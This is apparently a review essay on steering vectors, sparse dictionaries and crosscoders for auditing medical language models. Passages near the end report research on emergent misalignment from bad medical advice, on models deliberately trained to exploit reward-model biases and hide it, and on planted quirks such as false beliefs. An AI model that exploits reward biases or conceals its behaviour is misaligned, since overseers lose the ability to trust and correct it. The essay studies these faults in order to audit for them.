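A hospital that knows the department could also name it in the prompt. The specialist role in the table above is close to this, and it raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points across ten models. In Gemma-3-27B-pt, the role raised accuracy by 11.2 points, while steering raised average probability by 0.2 points. The difference in measures alone is unlikely to explain that gap. The role was less useful for open-ended questions. When two clinicians compared answers to orthopaedic questions, they preferred the ones written without a role by 41 to 23.

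Outside medicine, *AxBench* (2025) found that prompting and simple difference-of-means vectors steered models better than SAE features did. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the features in that comparison were poorly chosen. They took a general dictionary for Gemma 2 9B and matched its features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. They then kept the features most likely to affect the output and tuned each one's strength. Steering came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights, but did worse than prompting.

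Diagnosis codes could replace those tags in medicine, so the reply is encouraging for dictionaries trained on general text. However, the benchmark measures whether a model can work a concept such as baseball into a fluent answer, and getting a model to mention heart failure is much easier than getting it to diagnose it in the right patients.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues disagree with *AxBench* about difference-of-means vectors. On Qwen3-8B-Base at a strength of 30, the direction built through the dictionary raised the probability of the correct letter by 3.8 points, while the raw difference of means lowered it by 0.5. On II-Medical-8B at a strength of 100, the dictionary direction raised it by 7.3 points and the raw difference by 4.9. The dictionary direction leaves out whatever the dictionary can't reconstruct, and the researchers suspect that this omitted part correlates with the chapter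 but doesn't affect the model's answer. This is plausible, but they compared the two directions at only one layer per model.

### Why the best layer for reading is not the best layer for steering

The chapters were about equally easy to detect at every depth, but steering worked well only in some layers. In the Qwen models, the best ones were roughly 60 to 85% of the way through. In Qwen3-8B-Base, going from the weakest to the strongest push changed the right letter's probability by 0.283 at some layers, but by only 0.022 around the layer with the highest AUC. (Much of the 0.283 must be harm, since the best gain in this model was 0.07.)

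A detector works if the activations of two groups of notes lie far apart along $\hat{v}$. Steering works if the rest of the model responds to movement along $\hat{v}$. For a small push, the change in an answer's score $s$ is roughly

$$\Delta s \approx \alpha\; g \cdot \hat{v}$$

where $g$ is the gradient, a list of how much the score changes with each coordinate of the activation. If $g$ is perpendicular to $\hat{v}$, the push has almost no effect, however well $\hat{v}$ separates the notes. This was the case for the blood-thinner direction in the drug example.

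The same push also has less effect at later layers, because activations get longer with depth. In the radiology model RadVLM, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues measured an average length of 8 at the first layer and 1,412 at the last. A push of 30 would overwhelm the activation at the first layer and barely alter it at the last. This growth in length doesn't affect detection, because multiplying all the activations by the same number leaves the AUC unchanged.

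Vaidyanathan and colleagues think steering works best where the model turns its conclusions into words. That doesn't fit their Gemma models, where the best layers were between 2 and 11, all in the first quarter of the network. A simpler explanation is that a steering strength of 100 was too weak for Gemma's large activations, except in the early layers, where they are smallest.

The detection experiment also used the whole note, while the letter task steered only the last token. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that their classifier for emergencies was less accurate on the last token before a multiple-choice answer than on the case description. Its AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B, and from 1.00 to 0.53, which is close to guessing, in Qwen3-8B. When they removed or steered features related to the answer format in Gemma 3 4B, at most 2 of 60 answers changed.

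### A model that detects hazards but doesn't report them

Basu and colleagues study a more dangerous error, in which the model reassures a patient who needs urgent help. They used 400 short cases, 144 of which contained a hazard, such as anaphylaxis or a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the hazards (45%), yet a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. The researchers call this difference a knowledge-action gap and tried to close it in four ways.

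One experiment used Steerling-8B, a model with a built-in layer of 33,732 named medical concepts whose strengths a user can set directly. For Qwen, the researchers trained an SAE and fixed the 20 features most associated with hazards at their average strength in cases where the model had caught the hazard. The other two methods are nearly the same. Both subtract the average activation on missed hazards from the average on caught ones and add the result at the last token, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23.

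| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
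| Qwen, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Even the best method left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. In Steerling, switching off the hazard concepts worked best, which makes little sense as a way to detect more hazards. Switching off random concepts had much the same effect, so the changes probably come from disturbing the model in general.

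The SAE result is weak evidence against dictionaries. The researchers trained 16,384 features on only 62,662 tokens, and an average of 1,455 features were active per token, so the dictionary was hardly sparse. They think the intervention had no effect because later layers compensated for the change. But the method replaces the real activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, and that normally does some damage by itself. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues blended the two, their radiology reports got sharply worse once the reconstruction made up a quarter of the blend. Here, neither hazard features nor random ones changed a single output, so quite possibly the intervention never took effect.

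The probe's AUC probably overstates what the model knows. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that recognized only the source of the text, and learned nothing about medicine, would have an AUC of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{132}{144} - \frac{68}{256}\right) \approx 0.83$$

The probe already reached 0.964 at the first layer, so differences in style and vocabulary may account for much of its success.

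The 45% is also too low. The researchers counted a hazard as caught if the response contained a phrase such as "call your doctor", which missed responses that advised contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". A better parser raised the share to 73%, so the model had apparently reported about half of the "missed" hazards in different words. Basu and colleagues argue that the original parser affects steered and unsteered responses equally, but they used its output to decide which cases went into each average when they computed the steering vector. The vector may partly represent the difference between two wordings of the same advice, and some of the 19 corrections may be changes of wording.

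II-Medical-8B, one of the models in the chapter study, is a clearer example of the gap. It gives the same letter for about 98% of notes, yet just before it answers, its activation has an average projection of 74 on the right chapter's direction and −4.9 on the wrong ones. Steering raised the right letter's probability from 0.062 to 0.135, but the model was still wrong most of the time.

### Do the two studies conflict?

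The results of Basu and colleagues are compatible with those of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, because a direction can affect a model without correcting most of its errors. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that their directions have some effect, whereas Basu and colleagues apply a much stricter standard, which is whether steering corrects most missed hazards.

The more pessimistic study has the larger gain. At a strength of 10, the vector at layer 23 corrected 15 more hazards than it lost, or about 10 per hundred, compared with 1.1 to 2.3 per hundred for the chapter directions. It also did so without being given the right answer for each patient. But these counts cover only the hazardous cases. A vector that made the model equally more likely to raise the alarm for every patient would also correct missed hazards, and the comparison doesn't show how many of the 256 harmless cases would become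 false alarms.

### Steering radiology reports

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested steering on three models that write reports from chest x-rays. They trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on each model's activations as it wrote, so these are specialist dictionaries. For RadVLM, the training data came from 3,000 studies. To choose features, they switched off about 500 candidates per layer one at a time and counted the errors in 100 validation reports. They then set harmful features to zero, doubled helpful ones, and added only the resulting change:

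$$h' = h + \alpha\left[\text{decode}(z') - \text{decode}(z)\right]$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the feature strengths before and after editing. Whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct stays in $h$ untouched.

A combined score for report quality rose by 5.4%, 7.2% and 17.0% in the three models, relative to each model's starting score. The error counts for RadVLM are less encouraging. The researchers found the features using the MIMIC-CXR collection, and IU-Xray comes from a different hospital system.

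| Errors in RadVLM's reports | MIMIC-CXR, before | MIMIC-CXR, change | IU-Xray, before | IU-Xray, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed findings | 7,888 | −654 | 6,498 | −850 |
| False findings | 5,305 | +1,112 | 2,140 | +223 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | +168 | 203 | +76 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | +72 | 310 | −65 |
| All errors | 15,379 | +635 | 9,565 | −713 |

The method is meant to reduce hallucinations, but false findings on MIMIC-CXR rose by 21%. The score went up anyway because of how its largest component, GREEN, works. GREEN divides the number of findings that match the radiologist's report, $M$, by the total of matches and errors:

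$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{M}{M + E}$$

A report with 4 matches and 6 errors scores 0.40. If steering recovers one missed finding and adds two false ones, the report has 5 matches and 7 errors, and its score rises to 0.42.

The researchers see this as more complete reporting with some repeated stock phrases, and they note that other measures of quality also rose. Missing a collapsed lung is worse than remarking unnecessarily on a normal heart. But in one of their examples, steering added fluid around the lung and a partial lung collapse to an accurate report on a normal x-ray.

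The IU-Xray result is good evidence that the specialist features transfer between hospitals, because the researchers changed neither the features nor the settings. But the main results compare steered models only with unsteered ones, so they don't show how much better the chosen features are than random ones.

The features are another example of the difference between reading and steering. One fires most strongly on sentences that report fluid around the lung together with partial collapse. Switching it off made the model miss fewer findings and report more false ones, although those sentences might suggest that it would miss more. The researchers therefore chose features by measured effect, and they treat their descriptions of what the features fire on as tentative.

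### Directions found on general prompts

These medical studies leave open whether a steering vector for honesty or refusal, found on ordinary prompts, still works in a conversation with a patient. The closest evidence is in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024). They computed difference-of-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality and views, and tested the vectors on two chat models. For each question, they measured how quickly the model's preference for the target answer grew as they increased the steering strength.

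The effect of a steering vector varied widely between questions on the same topic. For several topics, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. Part of the variation came from whether the target answer was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they computed the vectors. A hospital that measured only a vector's average effect could miss a large group of patients for whom the vector made the answers worse.

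Tan and colleagues then tested vectors computed under one prompt on a different prompt, such as one telling the model to show less of the target behavior. Most vectors that worked under the original prompt also worked under the new one, though usually less well. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback, because people mostly want to steer a model that isn't already behaving as they wish. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers a way to spot bad vectors in advance. Vectors tend to be reliable when the individual differences averaged to produce them point in similar directions and the two groups of examples are well separated.

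Moving from ordinary questions to clinical conversations is a bigger change than switching prompts. Suppose a developer computes a refusal direction from requests about weapons and poisons and adds it to make a medical chatbot more cautious. If a parent asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a two-year-old who has just swallowed some tablets, the added direction could make the chatbot refuse to answer because the question resembles a request about poisoning. To find out, the developer would have to test the direction on urgent questions like this one as well as on requests that the chatbot should refuse.

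## What medical fine-tuning does to a model's features

Most medical language models began as general ones. Google trained Gemma further on medical data to make MedGemma, and other developers did the same with Qwen to make II-Medical-8B and with Gemma 2 to make Meditron3-Gemma2-2B. A dictionary or steering vector made for the general model may or may not still work on the medical one, depending on what fine-tuning changed. Existing features may fire more or less often. Their directions may rotate, so the model represents the same concept with a different pattern of activations. The model may also gain features for concepts it did not represent before.

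### Weaker, rotated or new

Suppose the general model represents bleeding risk along the first of two coordinates, and one patient's note gives the activation $(10, 0)$. The dictionary has a single feature, which points in exactly that direction. The table shows three things that fine-tuning might do to the activation on this note. (The numbers are invented.)

| What changed | New activation | Strength of the old feature | Length of the remainder |
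|---|---|---|---|
| The model represents bleeding more weakly | (8, 0) | 8 | 0 |
| The bleeding direction rotated | (8, 6) | 8 | 6 |
| The model gained a second feature | (10, 6) | 10 | 6 |

The easiest measurement is to run both models on the same text, pass all the activations through the old dictionary and compare how strongly each feature fires. This detects a change in strength, but a fall from 10 to 8 could mean either that the feature fires more weakly or that its direction has rotated. The remainder, which is the part of the activation the old dictionary doesn't reconstruct, separates those two cases. Distinguishing a rotation from a new feature requires many notes. After this rotation, the remainder is always three quarters of the old feature's measured strength, whereas a new feature leaves a remainder only when its own concept is present.

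Researchers can also measure rotation without a dictionary. In each model, they subtract the mean activation on notes without bleeding from the mean activation on notes with bleeding. They then compute the cosine similarity between the two resulting vectors, which is 0.8 in the rotated case. They usually train a crosscoder to look for new features.

### Old features at new strengths

Fine-tuning can change feature strengths a great deal while barely changing the activations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports this for Gemma 3 1B after separate fine-tuning on four tasks, none of them medical. After 2,000 examples of one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the activations at layer 22 had an average cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals. The feature strengths, computed with the original model's dictionary before and after fine-tuning,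 had a similarity of only 0.557. At layer 7, the similarity was 0.996 for activations and 0.874 for feature strengths.

The paper concludes that the meaning of the activations changes greatly even though the activations themselves stay similar. That may be partly right, but geometry alone can make activations look similar while their feature strengths look very different. Suppose an activation goes from $(100, 3, 0)$ to $(100, 0, 3)$, where the 100 is one of the huge, nearly constant values that Delisle and Tan documented. The two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.999. If the dictionary's constant term accounts for the 100 and each of the other coordinates has its own feature, the strengths go from $(3, 0)$ to $(0, 3)$, and their similarity is zero. The high similarity of the raw activations is therefore not very informative. Thresholds may also explain part of the low similarity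 between strengths, since a tiny change in an activation can switch a feature on or off. Adding random noise to the original activations, equal in size to the change from fine-tuning, would show how much of the drop thresholds explain.

The paper also finds that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to the task. For the sentence task, four of the ten features that most often switched on or off at layer 22 had labels about code. But ten features is a small sample, and some of the labels, which came from Neuronpedia, may be wrong.

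The changes are somewhat concentrated in a small share of features. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on 817 maths problems and used a general dictionary of 28,672 features to measure what changed. The 100 features that changed most, 0.35% of the dictionary, accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most-changed features to zero quickly lowered the model's accuracy on maths, while zeroing random features did little. Random features are a weak control, because most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive on any given problem.

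Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict the changes before any fine-tuning. They put a few worked answers from the training data into the original model's prompt and recorded which features responded. On a dataset about men's mental health, 57 of the 100 features that responded most were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. Chance alone would give an overlap of less than one, although frequently active features are likely to appear on both lists. A prompt doesn't alter the model's weights, so fine-tuning largely changed features that examples in a prompt could already turn up or down in the original model.

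Neither study could have found a new feature, because an old dictionary can describe a model only in terms of the features it has.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024. At each token, it reads the activations of both models and computes one set of feature strengths $f_j$. Each feature has two directions, one for each model:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{old}} = b^{\text{old}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{new}} = b^{\text{new}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{new}}$$

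If both models represent a concept, both directions need some length to reconstruct the activations. If only the fine-tuned model represents it, the old direction can shrink to nothing. The decoder-norm test compares the two lengths (norms):

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{old}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert,\ \lVert d_j^{\text{old}} \rVert\right)}\right)$$

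The score compares the lengths of a feature's direction before and after fine-tuning, and 0.5 means that they are equal. In the tests in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), a feature looks new if it scores at least 0.9, meaning that its old direction is at most a fifth as long as its new one. The angle between the two directions would show whether the feature had rotated.

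A crosscoder is much less suited to detecting changes in firing. Each feature has one strength per token for both models, so the crosscoder has no simple way to represent a feature that fires in one model but not the other. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the fine-tuned model uses in new places.

### Two ways an old feature can look new

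The original crosscoder has a sparsity penalty that depends on the lengths of both directions:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{old}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert \right)$$

Minder and colleagues show that this penalty can make shared features look new. In what they call Complete Shrinkage, the penalty reduces the old model's direction to zero even though that model also represents the concept, only more weakly. Suppose bleeding has a strength of 3 in the medical model and 0.9 in the old, general one, along the same direction, and let $\lambda = 2$. As in an ordinary dictionary, the penalty lowers each strength by $\lambda/2$, but not below zero. The crosscoder therefore reconstructs bleeding at a strength of 2 in the medical model and 0 in the general one, which gives the feature a score of 1. The true strengths would give 0.85, which is too low for the feature to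 count as new.

In Latent Decoupling, the general model's version of the concept ends up in a separate feature. Suppose both models represent bleeding along the same direction on exam questions, but only the general model does so on web pages and only the medical model does so on ward notes. Ideally, the crosscoder would learn three features: a shared one for exam questions, one for the general model on web pages, and one for the medical model on ward notes. But it could also learn just two, one for all bleeding in each model. If every direction has length 1 and every strength is 1, the penalties before multiplying by $\lambda$ are as follows.

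| Text | Penalty, three features | Penalty, two features | Active features out of three | Active features out of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Web page | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ward note | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The penalties are the same, and the version with two features takes up less of the dictionary. That version includes a "medical-only" feature for bleeding, although the general model represents bleeding well on exam questions.

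Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training and found 109 pairs of features with nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9), even though one feature in each pair seemed to exist only in the base model and the other only in the chat model. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features fired mainly on different texts. In those cases, the chat model seems to represent a concept the same way the base model does but use it in different contexts.

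Their remedy is a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on length. It keeps only the largest feature strengths across a batch of tokens, so about 100 features are active per token on average. On the exam questions, one active feature takes up less of this limit than two, so training favors the shared feature.

They also developed a check called Latent Scaling. For a feature that looks new, they find the scaling factor that best fits it to the old model's activations and the one that best fits it to the new model's, then divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the new model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is $0.9/3 = 0.3$. To see why a shared feature looked new, they repeat the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and on its error. A concept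 lost to shrinkage is still present in the error for the old model, while a decoupled one is present in the reconstruction.

### Hardly any features look new in a medical Gemma

Minder and colleagues used both kinds of crosscoder to compare the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with a medical model, Meditron3-Gemma2-2B. They trained the crosscoders on 50 million tokens of chat and 39 million tokens of medical text, made up of biomedical instructions, medical reasoning examples and material from PubMed. A figure caption describes the 39 million tokens as the medical model's own fine-tuning data, which contradicts the paper's main text. The last column of the table shows their results for chat training, for scale.

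| Number of features | Medical, original penalty | Medical, BatchTopK | Chat, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look new by decoder norm | 246 | 0 | 134 |
| Of these, false (ratio above 0.6) | 235 | 0 | 1 |
| Ratios below 0.2 | 7 | 13 | 301 |
| Ratios below 0.4 | 21 | 55 | 979 |
| Ratios below 0.6 | 35 | 158 | 2,035 |

With the original penalty, 96% of the 246 features that looked new were false, so almost none of them reflected what the model had learned from medical data.

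The last three rows count features by Latent Scaling alone, without the decoder-norm test. By this measure, the BatchTopK crosscoder found 13 features that are largely specific to the medical model, compared with 301 for chat training. The comparison doesn't describe these features, so they could be about diagnoses or just about the style of medical exam answers.

Even so, a count of zero new features doesn't prove that the model learned no new concepts. A BatchTopK crosscoder favors shared features, so one that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over one that lowers it by 1.0 in the medical model alone. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own budget of active features, which made more features look new, but more of them were also decoupled. The medical text was also limited. It included no hospital notes, and a concept that appears once in ten million tokens would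 occur about four times in it.

A crosscoder can also miss much of what fine-tuning changes. In the chat comparison, the researchers took the base model's activations, added the chat model's version of every feature, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. Over whole responses, this closed 59% of the gap to the chat model's predictions. Adding the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. If the same is true of Meditron, a crosscoder's features may not capture many of the changes made by fine-tuning.

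### Finding small changes

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can change a model's behavior a lot while barely changing its activations. Suppose the two models' activations have a length of 100 and differ by a vector of length 1. Ignoring the difference adds very little to the total error, so an ordinary crosscoder will rarely end up with a feature for it. To correct this, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that depends only on the difference:

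$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \Big\lVert \left(h^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{old}}\right) - \sum_{j \in U} f_j \left(d_j^{\text{new}} - d_j^{\text{old}}\right) \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $U$ is the 80% of the dictionary that they set aside for differences between the models. They also collect answers to 200,000 general prompts, half from each model, and run both models on these answers. They expect the answers to differ where fine-tuning had an effect, which would make the change easier to find.

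They tested the method on ten models with deliberately trained quirks, such as a false belief about baking or a secret word. Two of the ten, a Llama and a Qwen model, were trained on bad medical advice. For each model, the researchers took the three features with the most unequal lengths and checked whether steering with them produced or suppressed the quirk. In every model, at least one of the three did. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on only four or five models (the paper gives both numbers for one version), and they failed on the Llama model trained on bad medical advice. When the researchers used the new method to compare a model with an identical copy, they found no meaningful differences, with every length score between 0.492 and 0.506.

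This makes the Meditron result less conclusive, because a BatchTopK crosscoder can miss a change that has a large effect on behavior. But Kassem and colleagues knew in advance what each model had learned, and they did not test a model trained on ordinary medical text. Such training probably makes many small changes, and checking each by steering would be much harder without a known quirk to look for.

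### Bad medical advice and a general persona

Medical training data can also change a model through features that have nothing to do with medicine. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Kassem and colleagues found one feature that controlled this effect in their models. The examples that activated it most strongly were mostly about risky investments, cryptocurrency and exploitative role-play. When they strengthened the feature in the models trained on bad medical advice and asked general questions, the answers often contained reckless financial suggestions or other harmful ideas instead of medical advice. Subtracting the feature's direction made the fine-tuned models less harmful, but had a weaker effect than strengthening it.

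Adding the same direction to the original models also made them give harmful answers, so these models could already respond to it, although they normally behaved well. Because the researchers had found the feature by its unequal decoder norms, this result is another reason not to take the decoder-norm test literally.

A team at OpenAI had reported something similar in 2025, using a general dictionary on models fine-tuned on bad advice, including health advice. As Kassem and colleagues describe it, the team compared feature strengths before and after fine-tuning and searched the roughly 1,000 features that differed most. Some of these represented personas, or kinds of character a model can adopt. The directions that controlled the harmful behavior already existed in the original models, but they became reliably active only after fine-tuning.

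In this case, the medical data appears to have made an existing, general feature fire more. Someone who monitored only the features with medical labels would probably miss this change.

### Does the parent's dictionary still fit?

Training a new dictionary for every fine-tuned model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often reuse the parent model's. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for all three of their medical models. For II-Medical-8B, they also trained a new dictionary on the model's own activations at layer 24, with the same number of features and the same sparsity as the reused one. The new dictionary explained 97.4% of the variance. The two dictionaries' disease-chapter directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.835, with little variation across the 17 chapters (0.784 to 0.865).

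Two unrelated directions in a space this large would have a similarity close to zero, so the borrowed dictionary evidently still captures much of what distinguishes the chapters. But the result doesn't show how far fine-tuning rotated the chapter directions, because both dictionaries apparently describe the medical model's activations. Comparing the raw difference of means in II-Medical-8B with that in its parent, on the same notes, would measure the rotation directly. It is also unclear how much of the gap between 0.835 and 1 is due to fine-tuning. Training a second dictionary on the parent model from a different random start would show how well two dictionaries agree when the model is the same.

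The borrowed dictionary's features detected the chapters equally well in II-Medical-8B and its parent, with an AUC of 0.881 on held-out notes in both. However, the chapter directions did worse in the medical model, for unclear reasons.

MedGemma has no fresh dictionary to compare with the borrowed one. Steering did not beat random directions in the 4B version, and the researchers suspect that the borrowed dictionary is the cause. That is possible, but steering did beat random directions in the 27B version, which also had a borrowed dictionary.

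Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison of old and new dictionaries in *DLM-Scope*. They used Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They trained dictionaries on it with identical settings before and after general instruction tuning, then inserted both into the tuned model. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two had nearly the same effect on the model's predictions. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the old dictionary harmed predictions clearly more than the new one, especially while the tuned model was answering instructions.

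This result is compatible with the large change in feature strengths in Gemma 3 1B, because a dictionary can reconstruct an activation well from old features at new strengths. The two results suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how existing features fire, with the largest changes near the end of the network. But they come from different models and training data, and neither involved medicine. A borrowed dictionary could also pass Wang and colleagues' test while missing a feature that matters only on very few tokens.

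Reusing a dictionary seems to work less well when the new domain is very different from the old one. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* (2026) examines CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after fine-tuning with LoRA. As the target images became less like those in ImageNet, a generic dictionary's reconstructions got worse, classification from those reconstructions became less accurate, and the dictionary's features became less specific to particular classes. Retraining the dictionary on the fine-tuned model's activations recovered much of the loss.

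Medical scans look very unlike the photographs in ImageNet, so this result is a particular concern for medical imaging. But retraining fits a dictionary to the new images as well as to the new model, so the improvement alone doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the problem. Similarly, with text, if a general dictionary reconstructs ward notes badly in MedGemma, the next step should be to run ordinary Gemma on the same notes with the same dictionary. If the reconstruction is just as bad in ordinary Gemma, the notes are causing the problem rather than the medical fine-tuning.

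## Whether an audit of a medical model needs a medical dictionary

The case for training a medical dictionary before auditing a medical model has four premises: the audit must find faults that nobody listed beforehand, a general dictionary lacks features for some of those faults, a dictionary trained on medical text would have those features, and no method that needs fewer resources would find the faults. The third premise has the least evidence, partly because many of the faults that researchers have found in clinical models aren't medical concepts.

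### What it is worth to find nothing

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a medical model plays down physical symptoms in patients with a psychiatric history. If the dictionary has a feature for this fault, the auditor catches it 90% of the time, and otherwise never. There are no false alarms. Let $c$ be the coverage, which here means the chance that the dictionary has the feature. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has the fault anyway is

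$$\frac{0.1\,(1-0.9c)}{0.1\,(1-0.9c)+0.9}$$

The last column of the table assumes ten independent faults of this kind.

| Coverage | Chance of the fault after finding nothing | Chance that at least one of ten such faults remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 65% |
| 60% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 90% | 2.1% | 19% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 10% |

Finding nothing halves the chance of the fault at 60% coverage and cuts it to about a fifth of its original value at 90%. An auditor who hasn't measured coverage can only say that the chance is between 1.1% and 10%, and so learns little from the audit.

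The catch rate matters as much as coverage, because the formula multiplies the two. If reviewers catch only half of the faults for which a feature exists and the audit finds nothing, the chance of a fault is still 7.2% with the general dictionary's 60% coverage and 5.8% with 90% coverage. Keeping the general dictionary and raising the catch rate back to 90% lowers that chance to 4.9%, so better labels could help more than a new dictionary.

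A low catch rate is quite likely in practice. With 50 features active per token, a 2,000-token discharge summary produces 100,000 activations to look through. Anthropic's interpretability team described this problem in June 2026 and tried training a dictionary on the average activation of each turn in a conversation. When a language model compared these averaged features with per-token features as a complete description of a turn, it chose the averaged ones 77% of the time. But they were worse for picking out a particular turn from ten (74% against 95%), and averaging could easily hide a diagnosis that a note mentions once.

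### Faults that nobody listed

The best objection to looking for unknown faults is that researchers already know about the dangerous ones. Medical models can miss emergencies, overlook drug interactions and treat patients differently by race. Researchers can collect labelled examples of each fault, and then testing the model's answers or using a probe will usually work better than a dictionary.

Some real faults would not have been on anyone's list, though. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The team's method, which translates activations into written descriptions, suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to faulty training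 data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A medical model could pick up an equally odd fault from badly prepared notes. *Position* (2025) recommends SAEs for discovering unknowns like these.

In the Russian case, however, people noticed the fault by reading the model's answers, and the activations only helped to explain it. Auditors need the activations most when a fault doesn't show in the output. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that this is becoming more common because newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. For instance, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. A hospital that audits a model by reading its explanations should expect that method to become less reliable over time.

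### When a missing feature hides the cause

The most direct evidence that gaps in a dictionary can ruin an audit comes from a test at Anthropic. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, from rewarding chocolate in recipes to penalizing advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it does so. An automated auditor succeeds if it discovers that the model knows it is exploiting documented biases.

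Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that auditors in an earlier study succeeded with a dictionary trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. Their own dictionary, trained only on generic text, did not reliably help either. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. In a medical model, a general dictionary might have features for several odd pieces of advice but not for their common cause.

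It is less clear that this supports a *medical* dictionary. The dictionary that worked was trained on the documents that caused the fault, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the concern that it may have been little more than a complicated search engine for them. The medical equivalent would be a dictionary trained on the model's own fine-tuning data, not on textbooks or another hospital's notes. A developer has that data, but a hospital that buys the model usually doesn't. Anyone who has the data can also search it directly, and search alone did well when the auditors could search the pretraining documents, which included the invented ones.

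Searching requires a guess about what to look for, so a dictionary could still help when no single document reveals the fault. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that dictionaries also do badly in that situation, because most of their features represent concepts that appear often and directly in their training text.

### The triage audit

Fraile Navarro and colleagues used general dictionaries to audit a known failure. An earlier benchmark reported that 51.6% of emergency cases received advice that was not urgent enough, but the model had to answer with one of four letters. Fraile Navarro's team gave three models the same 60 cases and asked for either a letter or an answer in the model's own words.

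| Model | Accuracy with a letter | Accuracy in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 68.3% |

The smallest model got 14 cases right only when it answered in free text. In 13 of them, it chose the letter for seeing a doctor in a few weeks but correctly wrote that the patient should see one within 24 to 48 hours. Shuffling which option went with which letter raised its accuracy with letters to 69.8%, so much of its apparent failure was due to the layout of the options. The two larger models did better with letters, so the format doesn't always make a model look worse than it is.

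The dictionaries helped to show where in the model this happens. On the last token before the letter, where the three broadly medical features are inactive, features that peak on the multiple-choice instructions accounted for more than 91% of the total direct contribution to the letters' scores in both Gemma models. (This measure ignores anything that later layers do, and the researchers don't treat it as causal.)

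A medical dictionary would not have changed the main finding, because that finding came from changing the answer format and shuffling the options. It might have made the internal evidence harder to find, since a dictionary trained on ward notes would probably lack features for lettered options.

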